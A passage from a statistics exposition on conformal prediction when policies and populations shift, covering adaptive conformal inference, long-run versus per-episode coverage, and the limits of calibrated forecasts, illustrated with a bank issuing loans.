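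Coverage within a year also depends on how often the bank randomizes. If it draws a policy for each loan, about 90% of the year's returns fall in the interval. If it draws one policy in January and uses it all year, coverage for the year is either 95% or 85%, and only the average over many years is 90%.

The bank knows which policy it used for each loan, so it can calibrate the two separately. The half-widths are then 24.7 and 33.6, and each policy has 90% coverage. Separate calibration takes more data, since a 90% interval needs at least nine episodes per policy to be finite and many more to be reliable. A mixture of 1,000 policies would need at least 9,000 episodes, while a mixture of eight would need at least 72. Small mixtures are therefore useful for calibration as well as for limiting deployments.

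### Adjusting the interval after every outcome

Some operators never stop changing their policy. The world may also drift for outside reasons, in which case the stable model itself keeps moving, as Lee and Zrnic describe. Adaptive conformal inference, the method of *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, still gives a guarantee in these cases. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ, and sets each interval from the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores. After each outcome, it updates the level:

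αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, each hit raises the level by 0.0005, which narrows later intervals, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which widens them.

The level can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is the whole real line, so the next outcome can't be a miss, and the level rises again. Above 1 the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss, and the level falls. Since the level's total movement is η times the sum of all the terms α − errₜ, the excess or shortfall of misses is also limited. After T outcomes, the share of misses differs from α by at most

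(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT).

The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so the policy can change at any time, and people can respond to the policy or to the interval itself. But it takes a long time to become useful. With α₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 outcomes, which would take 36 years for a bank that observes 500 a year. Raising η to 0.05 reduces this to 1,900 outcomes, but then three misses in a row at the start make the next interval the whole real line.

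In the cycle at the start of this section, the method corrects stale calibration without a model of the feedback. The level falls from 10% to about 2.2%, because the 97.8% quantile of the stale errors is 2.28, the half-width that fresh calibration would give. The level then fluctuates, and five misses in a row would lower it from 2.2% to just below zero.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* tests the method on daily stock-market volatility, using a standard forecasting model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. The paper reports coverage over rolling 500-day windows for four stocks, chosen from twelve because ordinary calibration clearly failed on them. One was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility ordinary calibration failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage under the adaptive method always stayed within the range expected from independent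 misses with probability 10%, and the method also did well on the other eight stocks.

### Why long-run coverage does not protect single episodes

A forecaster who reports the whole real line nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage in the long run. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) explains that the right long-run frequency ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative sets. Extra coverage in other periods does not protect a borrower whose loan falls in a period of low coverage.

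Long episodes make this worse because the method learns only from completed returns. If a bank issues 500 loans before the first one ends, it has to set all 500 intervals without feedback from those loans.

Multivalid conformal prediction, a newer variant described in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), guarantees the right coverage both overall and among the rounds that use each threshold. This rules out alternating between sets that contain every outcome and empty sets, because the rounds with empty sets would miss the coverage target. But the method adapts slowly to abrupt changes, which a policy update can cause.

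Other methods aim for the right coverage over every stretch of time, not just over the whole sequence. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) summarizes these methods and studies an opponent who chooses new data in response to the learner's past actions, as a reacting population does. An operator may also want intervals at several coverage levels. Running the adaptive method separately for 80% and 90% can produce a 90% interval that does not contain the 80% one. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) prevents this by updating all the levels together.

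Liang and colleagues aim for coverage close to the target at each time, given the past data. Their method updates the calibration set when it detects drift. Its total error is close to the best possible, both for occasional jumps and for gradual drift. However, they assume that the data points are independent. Retraining breaks this assumption, because earlier outcomes determine the next model, which affects the next outcomes. An operator who fixes the schedule of policies in advance could still satisfy the assumption.

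Enforcing long-run coverage too strictly can harm coverage when nothing is changing. Over 10,000 independent outcomes, a perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that allowed the count to differ from 1,000 by only five would force the operator to widen or narrow good intervals just to correct the count. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, find how strict the requirement can be before this harm begins. They require the share of misses to stay within a multiple of T^(−b) of its target on every sequence, where T is the number of outcomes, and ask how much accuracy is lost when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

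If b is at most ½, the requirement does not worsen the rate, and the total coverage error over T rounds still needs to grow only like √T, as it does for split conformal calibration. If b is above ½, the total must grow at least like T^b in the worst case. Gui and colleagues achieve these rates by using the ordinary split conformal set and overriding it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the allowed range. At b = ½, the total error of adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps grows something like T^(3/4), which for 10,000 outcomes is ten times √T, ignoring constants. The override method therefore suits an operator who keeps each policy for a long time but can't be sure that people have stopped reacting to it.

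### Why calibrated forecasts do not give narrow sets

Perdomo's result on calibrated forecasts might seem to promise more than long-run coverage. It too allows any response to the forecast, however abrupt, provided that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts do not change people's features. A randomized forecast p is multicalibrated if

|E[c(x,p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in a chosen collection. One test might pick out young borrowers with forecasts near 30%, and the condition then requires their average outcome to be close to their average forecast.

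The method runs an online algorithm that keeps the total error on every test small for any sequence of outcomes, then draws at random from the forecasting rules the algorithm used. For 100 tests and a million cases, Perdomo's bound gives an error of at most about 0.02 with 95% confidence. For binary outcomes and squared loss, the resulting forecast is also a stable mixture if the tests include the right functions.

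A calibrated forecast can still leave the outcome nearly as uncertain as a coin flip. In Perdomo's example there are no features, and when the forecast is p, the probability that y = 1 is p + 0.01 if p is at most ½ and p − 0.01 if p is above ½, so no single forecast is correct. Choosing with equal probability between ½ and a number just above ½ gives a forecast that is correct on average, and its error on any continuous test can be made as small as one likes by moving the second number closer to ½. But each outcome then has a probability close to 50%, so a 90% prediction set has to include both.

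For outcomes on a continuous scale, calibration differs from coverage in another way, because it concerns only averages. A forecast of 0.5 is calibrated whether every outcome is 0.5 or half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. A 90% interval would be a single point in the first case but would have to run from 0 to 1 in the second.

A narrow set is possible in Perdomo's example, but only under a forecast that is slightly wrong. If the operator always forecasts 0, the outcome is 0 with probability 99%, so the set {0} meets a 90% target. Retraining would raise the forecast by 0.01 each round until it reached ½, where both outcomes are again about equally likely. To keep the narrow set, the operator has to freeze the forecast at 0 and calibrate on the resulting outcomes, even though a forecast of 0.01 would fit them better.
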